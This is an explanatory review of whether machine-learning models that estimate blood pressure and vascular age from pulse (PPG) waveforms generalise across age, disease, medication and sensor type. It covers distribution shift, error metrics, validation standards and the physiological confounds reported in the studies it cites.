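# Do pulse-waveform models generalise across age, illness, medication and sensors?

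## What is a pulse waveform, and what do models read from it?

Photoplethysmography (PPG) is an optical method that records the change in blood volume under the skin with each heartbeat. Charlton, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap*, date its clinical use to the 1980s, when hospitals adopted pulse oximeters, the devices that measure blood oxygen. In the 2010s manufacturers built similar sensors into smartwatches and fitness trackers, which now use them to track heart rate, heart rhythm and sleep. Researchers also train machine-learning models to estimate blood pressure from the recorded wave. These models estimate systolic pressure (SBP) and diastolic pressure (DBP), the highest and lowest arterial pressure in a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). An ordinary reading needs an inflatable cuff and captures only a few moments of the day.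 A watch could in principle estimate blood pressure the rest of the time.

Most of the large public training sets come from hospitals, where some patients have a catheter in an artery that records pressure at every beat. The question is how well a model trained on those patients works on the wrist of someone who may be thirty years younger, take different drugs or none, and wear a different type of sensor on a loose strap.

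*Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* (Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Weber-Boisvert and colleagues that covers part of this move. The team trained models on MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care recordings, and tested them on PPG-BP, a set of short recordings from 219 seated people with cuff readings, then swapped the two sets. The models lost nearly all their predictive power in both directions. After adjustment for heart rate, 20 of 31 pulse features still differed significantly between the sets. Both sets contain fingertip recordings, so the loss did not come from moving the sensor to the wrist.

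### From light to a pulse

A PPG sensor consists of a light-emitting diode and a photodetector. The diode shines light into the skin, and the detector measures how much passes through or comes back. Blood absorbs light, so the detector receives less whenever a heartbeat pushes more blood into the light's path. (Devices usually flip the trace, so that more blood appears as a higher value.) Most of the absorption has nothing to do with the heartbeat. Skin, bone, muscle, venous blood and the arterial blood that remains between beats all absorb a roughly constant amount. The usual model of the signal is therefore a sum:

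$$PPG(t) = DC + AC(t)$$

Here $DC$ is the large steady part and $AC(t)$ the small part that pulses. The ratio of AC to DC is the perfusion index, which *An Overview of the Sensors for Heart Rate Monitoring* relates to the tissue's blood supply. Because the pulsing part is small compared with the steady part, a cold hand or a tighter strap can change the apparent size of the pulse without any change in blood pressure. Mukkamala, Stergiou and Avolio (2022), in *Cuffless Blood Pressure Measurement*, advise dividing AC by DC before any further analysis, which reduces the effect of lighting, temperature and skin pigmentation.

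A hospital clip typically sends light through the fingertip. The wrist is too thick for that, so a watch measures reflected light, often green, with a wavelength of about 530 nanometres. According to estimates in the review *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements*, green light reaches only about 0.6 mm into the tissue. That is deep enough to reach the skin's capillary loops but not the deeper arterioles or the radial artery. Capillaries should hardly pulsate, yet the watch records a clear pulse, and researchers still argue about why. More broadly, Charlton, Allen and colleagues find no consensus on the physiological origin of the PPG signal. The signals a model receives from a finger clip and a watch may therefore come from different vessels, even on the same arm at the same moment.

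One pulse has four landmarks. It begins at the onset, or foot, and rises steeply (the upstroke) to the systolic peak, where the blood volume is greatest. The fall may include a dip, the dicrotic notch, which roughly coincides with the closing of the aortic valve and is often faint or missing at the wrist. A lower second hump, the diastolic peak, follows the notch. Waves reflected from the far ends of the arterial tree help to form it. Waveform morphology means the shape of a single pulse, including its height, upstroke, width, notch and second peak.

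### What the wave shows and what a model must infer

Heart rate can be read almost directly from the time between pulses. If successive pulses start 0.8 seconds apart, the heart is beating 75 times a minute, whatever the pulse's height and whether or not it has a notch. Models use the same intervals to assess rhythm. Atrial fibrillation, a common disorder in which the heart beats irregularly, appears mainly as erratic gaps between pulses. But Joshi, Saraboji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Diagnostics Using Photoplethysmography (PPG)* that PPG does not record the electrical activity of the atria, so atrial flutter or a run of premature beats can lead to a false result.

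A model has to infer blood pressure, because the sensor uses light to track blood volume and no height on its trace corresponds to a pressure such as 120 mmHg. It also has to infer arterial stiffness, which is how strongly the artery wall resists stretching. It can infer blood pressure from the timing of the pulse or from its shape.

The timing route has the better theory. Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave down the arteries, much faster than the blood itself flows, and the wave travels faster in a stiffer artery. The Moens–Korteweg equation, which treats the artery as an elastic tube, gives the pulse wave velocity:

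$$PWV = \sqrt{\frac{E\,h}{2\,r\,\rho}}$$

$E$ is the elastic modulus of the artery wall (the stiffness of its material), $h$ is the wall's thickness, $r$ is the artery's radius and $\rho$ is the density of blood. Pressure affects the wave's speed indirectly, through $E$, because an artery wall stiffens as pressure stretches it. Anything else that alters the wall or the radius also changes the speed. Increasing either $E$ or $h$ by 10% makes the wave about 5% faster.

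Pulse transit time (PTT) is the time the wave needs to travel between two arterial sites. Measuring it takes two synchronised sensors, which is awkward in a single wearable. Developers therefore often settle for pulse arrival time (PAT). They start the clock at the R-peak of an electrocardiogram (ECG), the sharp spike that marks the electrical activation of the heart's main chambers, and stop it when the pulse reaches the PPG sensor. The two times differ by the pre-ejection period (PEP), the delay between that electrical signal and the opening of the aortic valve:

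$$PAT = PEP + PTT$$

Because PAT includes PEP, which changes with stress, medication and the force of the heart's contraction, PAT can shorten even when the arteries haven't changed. This weakens its correlation with blood pressure. In a study of 2,309 surgical patients in Mukkamala and colleagues' review, the correlation within individuals between finger PAT and systolic pressure was −0.37. The review puts the general figure at about −0.5, which means timing accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in pressure. Converting transit time to pressure also requires constants that differ from person to person and drift with age. These are $K_1$ and $K_2$ in the formula that Mukkamala and colleagues derive, $P = K_1/\tau + K_2$, where $P$ is pressure and $\tau$ is transit time. Models therefore need cuff calibration, which adjusts them to one person using one or more cuff readings.

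The shape route needs only one optical sensor, which makes it the natural choice for a watch or a finger clip. It also has the weaker theory. Small arteries are viscoelastic, meaning that they stretch with a delay as well as with resistance. Mukkamala and colleagues describe them with the Kelvin–Voigt model:

$$\Delta V(\omega) = \frac{1}{j\omega\eta + E}\,\Delta P(\omega)$$

$\Delta P$ and $\Delta V$ are the pulsing parts of the pressure wave and the PPG wave at frequency $\omega$, $j$ is the imaginary unit, $E$ is again the stiffness of the wall and $\eta$ is its viscosity. The PPG wave is a smoothed copy of the pressure wave at the same spot. A stiffer wall makes the copy smaller, and the ratio of $E$ to $\eta$ determines how much fine detail it keeps. A model could learn to undo the smoothing if $E$ and $\eta$ stayed fixed, but they vary constantly with the tension of the muscle in the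 artery wall and with transmural pressure, which is the pressure inside the artery minus the pressure outside it. The equation also links only the pulsing parts of the two waves, so the absolute level of pressure affects the PPG only indirectly, by changing $E$ and $\eta$.

With no formula to invert, modellers measure many aspects of the pulse and let a statistical model find the relation. Potail and colleagues list the common features, and each of them has a competing explanation:

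| Feature of the pulse | What modellers want from it | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the systolic peak | Blood volume per pulse | Contact between sensor and skin |
| Slope of the upstroke | Ejection by the heart, arterial stiffness | Motion, filtering |
| Rise time from onset to peak | Speed of the wave | Errors in locating either landmark |
| Pulse width | Duration of filling and emptying | Heart rate |
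| Dicrotic notch | Valve closure, reflected waves | Site: often absent at the wrist |
| Peaks of the first and second derivatives | Fine detail of the shape | Noise, which differentiation amplifies |

Mukkamala and colleagues found a few studies in which features of the finger pulse waveform cut the error in estimated blood pressure by about 10% compared with a model without the waveform. In many other studies, the pressures barely varied or the model also received data such as age, so the waveform's own contribution is hard to isolate.

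### The processing chain

In most systems, the sensor records the light, and software filters out slow drift from breathing and fast electrical noise. The software then cuts the signal into single beats or fixed-length windows and discards those of poor quality. A feature-based system measures quantities like those in the table and feeds them to a regression model. In a deep-learning system, a neural network takes the signal samples directly and learns its own features during training. Many systems add cuff calibration before the final estimate, but a calibration-free model makes its estimate without any cuff reading from the person being measured.

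In a typical deep-learning benchmark, *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025) trained five networks on PulseDB, a public collection of ten-second segments from patients in surgery and intensive care. Each segment is sampled 125 times a second, so the network takes in 1,250 numbers and outputs two, one for SBP and one for DBP. Because the networks average over time near the end, they also accept shorter windows, down to the 2.1-second recordings in PPG-BP (two or three heartbeats).

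Filtering may shift the landmarks from which the software computes rise time or notch timing. Discarding poor segments makes the system look better than it is, because the remaining data are cleaner than what the device actually records. A large network trained on few people can fit the quirks of a sensor or the identity of a patient instead of anything related to blood pressure. In a comparison by González and colleagues, which Potail and colleagues cite, feature-based models did best on the two smaller datasets and deep networks did best only on the largest.

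### Three ways the data can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If $X$ is the pulse wave and $Y$ is the corresponding blood pressure, the training data are a sample from the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$. A shift can take three forms.

In covariate shift, the distribution of waves, $P(X)$, changes, while the distribution of pressures for a given wave, $P(Y|X)$, stays the same. For example, a hospital dataset might contain few pulses with a faint notch, while nearly all pulses from a new group of wearers have one. If these pulses go with the same pressures in both groups, the model's only problem is that it was trained on too few of them, and more examples would help.

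In label shift, blood pressures differ between datasets, but people at a given pressure still produce the same range of waves. This happens even between datasets from the same source. The Sensors dataset and part of PulseDB both come from MIMIC-III, yet Moulaeifard and colleagues report a mean systolic pressure of 134 mmHg in Sensors and 123 mmHg in that part of PulseDB. The surgical part of PulseDB has a mean of 116 mmHg. A network trained to minimise squared error, as theirs were, tends to predict closer to the average of its training data when the wave gives less information about pressure. If a network trained on the surgical data predicted that average for every Sensors patient, its readings would be about 19 mmHg too low on average.

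In concept shift, the same wave corresponds to a different pressure, so $P(Y|X)$ changes. Mukkamala and colleagues give an example. Mental arithmetic raises blood pressure and makes the PPG pulse taller, because the heart ejects more blood per beat. A cold pressor test, in which a person typically holds a hand in ice water, raises pressure by a similar amount but makes the pulse smaller, because muscle tightens the artery walls. A model trained only on the first pattern would output a falling pressure during the cold pressor test, when pressure is rising.

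Telling the forms of shift apart matters because they need different remedies. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that fails at a second hospital. The input data look different there, so the staff try the standard remedy for covariate shift, giving more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients. This barely helps, because the second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient. Only recalibrating the measurements solves the problem. Butler and colleagues also expect most shifts in healthcare to combine several forms. A pulse-wave model moved from hospital monitors to wrist devices will usually be affected by all three at once.

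### Measuring the error

For each reading, let $e_i$ be the estimated pressure minus the reference pressure, and let $n$ be the number of readings. Three summaries recur in the literature:

$$MAE = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i| \qquad ME = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \qquad SD = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i - ME)^2}$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. The mean error (ME), or bias, keeps the sign, so it shows whether a model reads too high or too low overall. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the errors scatter around the bias. If five errors are +12, −10, +8, −9 and −1 mmHg, the MAE is 8 mmHg and the SD is 9.9 mmHg, but the bias is zero because the positive and negative errors cancel out.

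Elgendi, Haugg and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for evaluating photoplethysmography-based algorithms for blood pressure assessment*, warn that a model can reach a bias near zero by always predicting the dataset's average pressure, without using the pulse at all. The mean absolute error (MAE) of such a model depends on how much the pressures vary. If they follow a bell curve, it is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. Based on figures from Moulaeifard and colleagues, that is about 18 mmHg systolic for the intensive-care part of PulseDB and about 12 mmHg for BCG, a small dataset of mostly healthy people. An MAE of 12 mmHg would therefore be a real improvement over predicting the average on the intensive-care data, but no improvement on BCG.

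The usual accuracy limits for blood pressure measurement come from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body. They are now part of ISO 81060-2:2018, a joint standard with the European Society of Hypertension and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Recommendations and Practical Guidance for Performing and Reporting Validation Studies*, by Stergiou, Palatini and colleagues, explains how to apply it. A study needs at least 85 people with three valid comparisons each, or 255 pairs in all. Two trained observers sharing a stethoscope take the reference readings. For both systolic and diastolic pressure, the mean difference must be within ±5 mmHg and the SD must not exceed 8 mmHg. A further test averages the three differences for each person and limits the SD of those 85 averages to 6.95 mmHg if the mean difference is zero and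 4.79 mmHg if it is ±5 mmHg. The sample must also include unusual pressures, with at least 5% of systolic readings at or below 100 mmHg and at least 5% at or above 160 mmHg.

A pass still allows large individual errors. With a bias of 5 and an SD of 8, about 95% of bell-shaped errors fall between −11 and +21 mmHg. The limits do not include MAE, which most machine-learning papers report, but for unbiased, bell-shaped errors, an SD of 8 corresponds roughly to an MAE of 6.4.

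All this applies to automatic cuff devices that take one reading at a time. Stergiou and colleagues state that the standard is not appropriate for continuous cuffless monitors. PPG researchers use its two main numbers anyway, but according to Elgendi and colleagues they seldom follow the rest of the protocol, because it takes so much effort.

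## How do age and disease change the pulse waveform?

An average error over a whole study can hide opposite errors in young and old people, because age changes the shape of the pulse even when blood pressure stays the same. The change begins in the walls of the aorta and the other large arteries, which contain elastin, a fibre that stretches easily and springs back, and collagen, which is much stiffer. Charlton, Paliakaite and colleagues (2021) explain in *Assessing hemodynamics from the photoplethysmogram to gain insights into vascular age*, a review of 162 articles, that elastin bears much of the stress at low pressure and collagen takes over more of it as pressure rises. With age, elastin fatigues and fractures. Collagen becomes denser and its fibres link together, according to *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring*. An old artery therefore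 relies at ordinary pressure on the stiff collagen that a young artery needs mainly at high pressure.

The pulse travels faster in arteries with stiffer walls. Its speed in the aorta rises from about 6 metres per second in young adults to about 10 in the elderly. Under the Moens–Korteweg equation, speed is proportional to the square root of $Eh/r$, where $E$ is the wall's elastic modulus, $h$ its thickness and $r$ the artery's radius, so $Eh/r$ must increase by a factor of $(10/6)^2$, or about 2.8.

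The pulse wave from each heartbeat reaches the finger by two routes. One part travels straight down the arm and forms the main peak. The other travels down the aorta, reflects from the small arteries of the lower body, and comes back up before entering the arm. *On the Analysis of Fingertip Photoplethysmogram Signals* notes that the arm has little effect on the delay between the two parts because both travel through it. The delay depends on the trip down the trunk and back, and Charlton and colleagues put this delay at about four times the wave's transit time through the aorta.

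As the pulse wave speeds up, its reflection returns sooner. The hump it creates moves up the falling side of the pulse, the notch in front of it gets shallower, and eventually the hump merges with the main peak. Researchers grade this progression from class 1, common in young adults, where the notch and second peak are clear, to class 4, typical of the elderly, where both are absent.

### Measuring vascular age

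Vascular age is the apparent age of a person's arteries, which may differ from the number of years since birth. Two common measures of it use the second peak. The stiffness index (SI) divides body height $h$, which represents the length of the wave's path, by the time $\Delta T$ between the two peaks. The reflection index (RI) compares the heights of the peaks:

$$SI = \frac{h}{\Delta T} \qquad RI = \frac{\text{height of second peak}}{\text{height of main peak}} \times 100\%$$

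*Assessment of vascular function in individuals with hyperglycemia* treats SI as a marker of stiffness in the large arteries and RI as a marker of muscle tone in the small ones. In *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them*, Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined SI in finger-pulse recordings from 170,624 people in UK Biobank, a British health study. Median SI rose from 7.3 m/s at age 40 to 9.9 m/s at age 70. For someone 1.70 metres tall, this corresponds to the second peak following the main one by 233 milliseconds at 40 and 172 milliseconds at 70.

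Both indices need a second peak, or at least a bend where it used to be. The second-derivative ageing index (AGI) can do without one. Software differentiates the pulse twice, which turns faint bends into distinct peaks and troughs, and then measures the first five, labelled $a$ to $e$. Point $a$ belongs to the start of the upstroke and point $e$ to the notch. The index is

$$AGI = \frac{b - c - d - e}{a}$$

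With age the trough at $b$ becomes shallower and the trough at $d$ deeper, and both changes raise the index. In *Variations in the Second Derivative of a Photoplethysmogram with Age*, Choi and Park (2022) measured the index in 300 healthy Koreans aged 19 to 69 and fitted the line $AGI = 0.0162 \times \text{age} - 1.1389$, which gives −0.73 at age 25 and −0.09 at age 65. The ratio $b/a$ also differed by sex, averaging −0.55 in women and −0.65 in men. This difference is as large as the change over 22 years of ageing on the fitted line.

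These values do not transfer well between studies. In *Photoplethysmography acceleration indices as digital biomarkers of cardiometabolic health*, Diana, Otesteanu and colleagues (2026) found a mean AGI of −1.08 in 45 healthy people whose average age was 48. On Choi and Park's line, that value corresponds to an age of three. Differences in sensors, filters and the rules for locating the five points probably explain much of the gap, so a model trained on one team's values would be inaccurate on the other's.

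The correlation with age also depends on whom researchers study. Diana and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Takazawa and colleagues, who examined 100 people from each of six decades of life and found a correlation of 0.80 between AGI and age. A later study in the review by Charlton and colleagues found 0.42. A simulation in *Modeling arterial pulse waves in healthy aging* suggests one reason why these indices perform better across wide age ranges. Across all ages, three PPG indices each accounted for 66–70% of the variance in aortic wave speed, but SI and RI accounted for less among virtual 45-year-olds. Large arteries widen with age, which raises SI and RI in the simulation, so part of their association with wave speed across all ages comes from age itself.

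The indices are much weaker predictors of age for a single person. A quarter of the 40-year-olds in UK Biobank had an SI of 8.8 m/s or more, which is above the median for 50-year-olds. When Karpurapu and colleagues predicted age from SI alone, the mean absolute error was 6.85 years, compared with 6.98 years for guessing the average age every time and 5.24 years for a neural network given the whole pulse.

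They use this result to challenge Apple, whose researchers trained an age model on 213,593 people with smartwatches. Its MAE was 2.43 years, according to *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (2026). The results are not directly comparable, because UK Biobank stores one finger pulse per recording, whereas Apple collected wrist signals over long periods. In *Smartwatch Photoplethysmography-Derived Heart Age via ECG-Guided Cross-Modal Pretraining* (2026), the error in estimated age fell as researchers combined more recordings from the same person. The UK Biobank test is therefore evidence of a limit on what a single pulse can reveal, and weaker evidence about weeks of data. But Apple has released neither its data nor its model, so outsiders cannot check its figure.

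### Age at the same blood pressure

Blood pressure rises with age, so differences between young and old pulses could simply be due to pressure. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Age-associated photoplethysmographic features across systolic blood pressure strata* by sorting patients into four bands of measured systolic pressure and comparing 27 features of the signal between age groups within each band. They recruited 1,163 cardiology outpatients in Taichung, Taiwan, 503 of them under 65 and 660 aged 65 or over. After ten minutes' rest, each patient had two cuff readings and a 90-second infrared recording at the left index finger.

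Eleven features differed by age in all four bands, and ten still did after correction for multiple comparisons. Six of the eleven are widths of the same peak at different heights, so the count slightly overstates the number of separate differences. The others are rise time, the ratio of rise time to the time between the notch and the end of the pulse, the beat-to-beat variation in pulse area, and two frequency ratios. The first frequency ratio, H2/H1, compares the part of the wave that repeats twice per heartbeat with the part that repeats once, and is low in a smooth, rounded pulse. The second, LF/HF, compares slow with fast variation in beat timing. It was lower in older patients in every band, by 31% in the lowest band and 57% in the highest, but its precision is limited because a 90-second recording contains few slow cycles. The table gives the group means for three features, with the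 under-65s first.

| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Patients | Width at half height (% of beat) | Rise time (ms) | H2/H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 or below | 112 / 88 | 20.19 / 21.19 | 185 / 208 | 0.73 / 0.59 |
| 121–139 | 188 / 230 | 20.56 / 22.15 | 192 / 215 | 0.74 / 0.50 |
| 140–159 | 141 / 233 | 21.18 / 22.39 | 191 / 220 | 0.67 / 0.46 |
| 160 or above | 62 / 109 | 21.35 / 23.96 | 189 / 226 | 0.71 / 0.41 |

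Rise time varies far more with age than with blood pressure. Among patients under 65, it differs by only 4 milliseconds between the lowest and highest pressure bands, but within the lowest band it is 23 milliseconds longer in patients 65 or over than in younger patients. Pulse width varies with both age and pressure. Among patients under 65, it is 1.16 percentage points greater in the highest band than in the lowest, and at normal pressure it is 1.00 point greater in patients 65 or over than in younger patients.

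The likely explanation for a later peak, even when the wave travels faster, is that the reflection now overlaps the main peak and delays the highest point of the pulse. Lin and colleagues did not measure wave speed, so their data cannot confirm this.

The other 16 features did not separate the age groups consistently. Total pulse area and two measures of irregularity between beats differed between age groups in the three higher bands but not in the lowest. Slow variation in the timing of beats was lower in older patients in the lowest band but higher in the next one.

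All eleven features were still associated with age after the team adjusted for blood pressure, sex, body mass index, several diseases and classes of blood pressure drug. But the full statistical models explained at most 20% of the variation between people. A formal test found no reliable difference in the age gaps between blood pressure bands, although the gaps look wider at high pressure. Heart failure was more common in the younger patients (18%) than in the older ones (13%), so the gap between young and old could be larger in the general population.

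### What diseases change

High blood pressure immediately changes the shape of the pulse by shifting load onto collagen in the artery wall. If it persists for years, the wall also thickens and stiffens, which changes the pulse further. Diana and colleagues compared 68 people with raised pressure with the 45 healthy people, all from PPG-BP, the fingertip database that Weber-Boisvert's team used. Mean AGI was −0.72 in the raised-pressure group and −1.08 in the healthy group, a difference of 1.33 standard deviations, even though 37 of the 68 people had only pre-hypertension. The raised-pressure group was also 15 years older on average, but the difference in AGI persisted after the team adjusted for age and heart rate. The two groups' values overlapped considerably, so an index like this cannot reliably classify an individual on its own.

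The same study included only 20 participants with diabetes, 17 of whom also had raised blood pressure. Their pulses differed in shape from those of the hypertensive group mainly in $b/a$, which averaged −0.79 with diabetes, −0.89 with hypertension alone and −0.98 in healthy people. After adjustment for age and heart rate, the gap between the diabetic and hypertensive groups was 0.105 (95% confidence interval 0.066 to 0.144). Diana and colleagues suggest that chronically high blood sugar alters the structure of the artery wall in a distinct way. The database does not include blood sugar control, treatment or the duration of the disease, so a heavier overall burden of illness could also explain the gap.

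Peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, mainly affects the strength and timing of the pulse. It usually occurs in the legs and affects about 15% of people aged 70 and over. A narrowed leg artery can weaken or abolish the pulse at the toe. It can also delay the pulse by 20 to 80 milliseconds, according to the vascular-age review by Charlton and colleagues, compared with a normal difference of only 30 to 100 milliseconds between its arrival at the finger and at the toe. Stiff arteries speed up the pulse and narrowed ones delay it, so the timing can look normal in a person with both. One leg is often worse than the other, so clinicians can compare the pulses at the two big toes. Methods that use toe pulses have detected significant disease with more than 86% accuracy. A watch records from an arm, where the pulse may look normal.

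In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly or fills too poorly to meet the body's needs. There is little evidence on how this changes the pulse waveform. Lin and colleagues' sample included about 175 patients with heart failure, but they only adjusted for the diagnosis and did not report its separate effect. There are good reasons to expect one. In the simulation of healthy ageing, changing the volume of blood pumped per beat altered the waveform indices even when the arteries stayed the same, so a weak heart should produce a smaller pulse. A weak heart may also take longer to open the aortic valve, which lengthens pulse arrival time and would cause a model that relies on timing to underestimate blood pressure.

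Atrial fibrillation makes the heartbeat irregular, which changes the pulse shape. When one beat follows another quickly, the heart has less time to fill and ejects less blood, so pulse height and form vary from beat to beat. Joshi and colleagues list varying pulse shape and a missing notch among its signs. A missing notch is also a sign of old age, so a model that relies on shape could estimate that a middle-aged person in atrial fibrillation is much older. Blood pressure also varies between beats, which makes a single cuff reading a poor reference. Researchers often avoid the problem by leaving these patients out. Lin and colleagues excluded people with a documented arrhythmia or severe peripheral artery disease, and a blood pressure model trained on such a sample lacks examples of the pulses that are hardest to interpret.

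### Vascular age as a stand-in for pressure

Age, disease and blood pressure tend to rise together. In Lin and colleagues' sample, mean age rose from 62 in the lowest pressure band to 67 in the highest. In Diana and colleagues' sample, the healthy group had a mean age of 48 and a mean systolic pressure of 107 mmHg, compared with 63 and 141 mmHg in the group with raised pressure. A model trained to predict pressure can therefore reduce its error by using anything that correlates with pressure, including signs of arterial ageing.

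An invented example illustrates the problem. Suppose that systolic pressure averages 110 mmHg at age 30 and rises by 0.6 mmHg a year, and that people of the same age scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 12 mmHg. A model that reads age perfectly from the pulse, and learns nothing else from it, would output

$$\widehat{SBP} = 110 + 0.6 \times (\text{age} - 30)$$

If the errors follow a bell curve, the model's mean absolute error is about 9.6 mmHg. Always guessing the average blood pressure would give about 12.3 mmHg if ages have a standard deviation of 16 years, so the model seems to have learned something about blood pressure. However, it outputs 110 mmHg for a 30-year-old with a systolic pressure of 155, which is 45 mmHg too low, and 134 mmHg for a 70-year-old with a pressure of 115, which is 19 mmHg too high. Its output also stays the same all day, even when the person's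 pressure changes, because it depends only on age.

In a table from Lin and colleagues, mean pulse width was 21.19% in older patients with systolic pressures of 120 or below and 21.18% in younger patients with pressures of 140–159. A model that learned to estimate pressure from pulse width in the younger patients would classify the average older patient with normal pressure as hypertensive. A model trained on the older patients would estimate a near-normal pressure for the average younger patient whose pressure was 160 or above. This is concept shift, because the same measurement corresponds to different pressures in the two groups.

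A model might separate the effects of age and pressure by combining features. Rise time responds mostly to age, and pulse width responds to both age and pressure, so in principle the model could estimate age from rise time and subtract the effect of age on pulse width. This is hard because individuals vary so much. Lin and colleagues' model for rise time included pressure, age, diseases and drugs but explained less than 7% of the variation, so a correction for any one person would have a large error.

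Timing has the same weakness. Yamanaka, Morikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation*, collected data from 84 people aged from their twenties to over 85. They noticed that people with almost the same pulse transit time had clearly different pressures, while each person's own pressure was mostly stable. They trained a classifier to sort people into five groups, from very low to very high pressure for a given transit time, and then fitted a separate formula for each group. This cut the standard deviation of the systolic error from 17.05 to 7.74 mmHg. The square root of body weight ranked second among the selected features. Weight, like age, helps to identify what kind of person is wearing the sensor but cannot track changes in pressure during the day, so the smaller error does not show that the system follows those changes.

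The relationship between arterial ageing and diastolic pressure reverses in later life. Webb (2020), in *Progression of Arterial Stiffness is Associated With Midlife Diastolic Blood Pressure*, analysed 169,742 UK Biobank participants. Average systolic pressure kept rising with age, but average diastolic pressure peaked at 55 in men and 58 in women and then fell. A model trained on people under 50 would learn that older arteries go with higher diastolic pressure and would wrongly apply that rule to 75-year-olds.

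An estimate of vascular age can still help indicate long-term risk, even if it is a poor guide to current blood pressure. In the smartwatch study of heart age, people whose estimated heart age was high for their years had more hypertension than others of similar age. In Apple's study, a similar gap between estimated and actual age predicted later cardiovascular disease.

### Following the same people over years

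Most of this evidence comes from cross-sectional studies, which measure people of different ages once each. The 70-year-olds in such a study were born 30 years before the 40-year-olds, so they may have smoked more or eaten differently. The study also misses people of their generation who died younger. The difference between the age groups is therefore not necessarily how any one person's pulse waveform will change with age.

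Webb also examined repeated measurements from 13,761 people whose stiffness index was taken again four to nine years later. Among those who returned for the second follow-up, after a median of about 8.5 years, the index had risen by 0.50 m/s on average, or 0.31 m/s after Webb corrected for differences between assessment centres. The cross-sectional medians from Karpurapu and colleagues imply a rise of about 0.74 m/s over the same period. Healthier people were more likely to return, which may explain part of the gap. At baseline, 20.5% of those who attended the second follow-up had hypertension, compared with 27.2% of everyone whose stiffness was measured then.

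The individual readings were far less stable than the averages. Webb calculated an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone's repeat readings agree perfectly and near 0 when a person's two readings are no more alike than two strangers' readings. It was 0.58 for systolic pressure and only 0.18 for the stiffness index. Even the notch in a person's pulse was often present at one visit and absent at another. Webb attributes part of this variation to the finger device, which was quick to use but less reproducible than other methods. A change in one person's index over a few years is therefore weak evidence about that person's arteries.

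The repeated measurements also suggest that blood pressure and arterial stiffness influence each other. Higher diastolic pressure in midlife was the strongest predictor of later stiffening, and a higher stiffness index at the start predicted a later rise in systolic pressure. Diana and colleagues cite a study by Otsuka and colleagues that followed 902 middle-aged men with normal blood pressure and found that the waveform ratio $d/a$ predicted which of them would develop hypertension. A model that treated a ratio typical of future hypertension as a sign of current high pressure would have been wrong about these men on the day of the recording, even if their pressure rose years later.

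## How do drugs change the waveform and its link to blood pressure?

A drug can change the arteries in minutes, whereas ageing takes years. Nitroglycerin, a nitrate that doctors prescribe for chest pain, relaxes the muscle in artery walls soon after a tablet dissolves under the tongue. Block, Yavarimanesh and colleagues (2020), in *Conventional pulse transit times as markers of blood pressure changes in humans*, gave 0.4 mg to volunteers whose systolic pressure was at least 110 mmHg. On average, systolic pressure fell, diastolic pressure did not change, and the PPG pulse became taller. The volunteers also did a cold pressor test, in which they kept a foot in water at 4 °C for two minutes. This raised their pressure but made the pulse smaller, as in the earlier example of concept shift.

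Pulse height can move against blood pressure because it depends on the artery as well as on the pressure inside it. Block and colleagues treat it as approximately a product:

$$\Delta V \approx C \times PP$$

The height of the pulse is $\Delta V = C \times PP$, where $C$ is the compliance of the local artery (how much its volume grows for each extra mmHg) and $PP$ is the pulse pressure, or systolic minus diastolic pressure. To use invented numbers, if a nitrate cuts pulse pressure by 15% and raises compliance by 40%, the pulse grows by 19%. If cold water raises pulse pressure by 10% and cuts compliance by 30%, the pulse shrinks by 23%. A model trained on people who take no nitrates might learn that a taller pulse goes with a higher systolic pressure. Because of this concept shift within one person, it would output a rise after a nitrate tablet while the pressure was falling.

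Nitrates also change the pulse's shape by relaxing the arteries, which then reflect less of the pulse wave. This lowers the second hump and the reflection index. In an older person whose second hump has already merged with the main peak, weaker reflection may instead make the peak come earlier. The pulse would then look like a younger person's, and a model that relies on signs of vascular age would lower its pressure estimate by an amount that has little to do with the actual fall in pressure.

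### Drugs that constrict the arteries

In shock, blood pressure drops too low to supply the organs, and doctors often infuse drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *Pulse arrival time as a surrogate of blood pressure* (Finnegan, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) tested one such drug, phenylephrine, in healthy volunteers with an average age of about 30. The researchers set the infusion rate by body weight, reached the peak rate 14 minutes into the session and held it for six minutes, while a cuff measured blood pressure every minute. In the 27 people with usable data, systolic pressure rose by 21.1 mmHg on average and diastolic pressure by 13.8 mmHg. The pulse's transit time fell by 16.8 milliseconds, as theory predicts for stiffer arteries.

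The median correlation between pulse arrival time and systolic pressure was −0.89, much stronger than the −0.5 or so typical of finger timing. But the pressure change per millisecond ranged from 0.47 to 2.95 mmHg across volunteers, so a pulse that arrives 10 milliseconds earlier would mean a rise of about 5 mmHg in one person and 29 mmHg in another. When the team fitted a curve to each volunteer's own readings, the root-mean-square error for systolic pressure, a measure that gives large errors more weight, was 5.5 mmHg. Three published formulas based on population averages had errors of 8.5, 11.0 and 43.8 mmHg.

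Heart rate and blood pressure tend to rise together during exercise or mental stress, but when phenylephrine raises blood pressure, the body responds by slowing the heart. Finnegan and colleagues observed heart rates of around 40 beats a minute at peak infusion. A model could easily learn to treat a slow pulse as a sign of low pressure, and it would then be wrong in patients whose pressure a doctor is raising with the drug. The slower heart rate also changes pulse width and other features that depend on the length of the beat.

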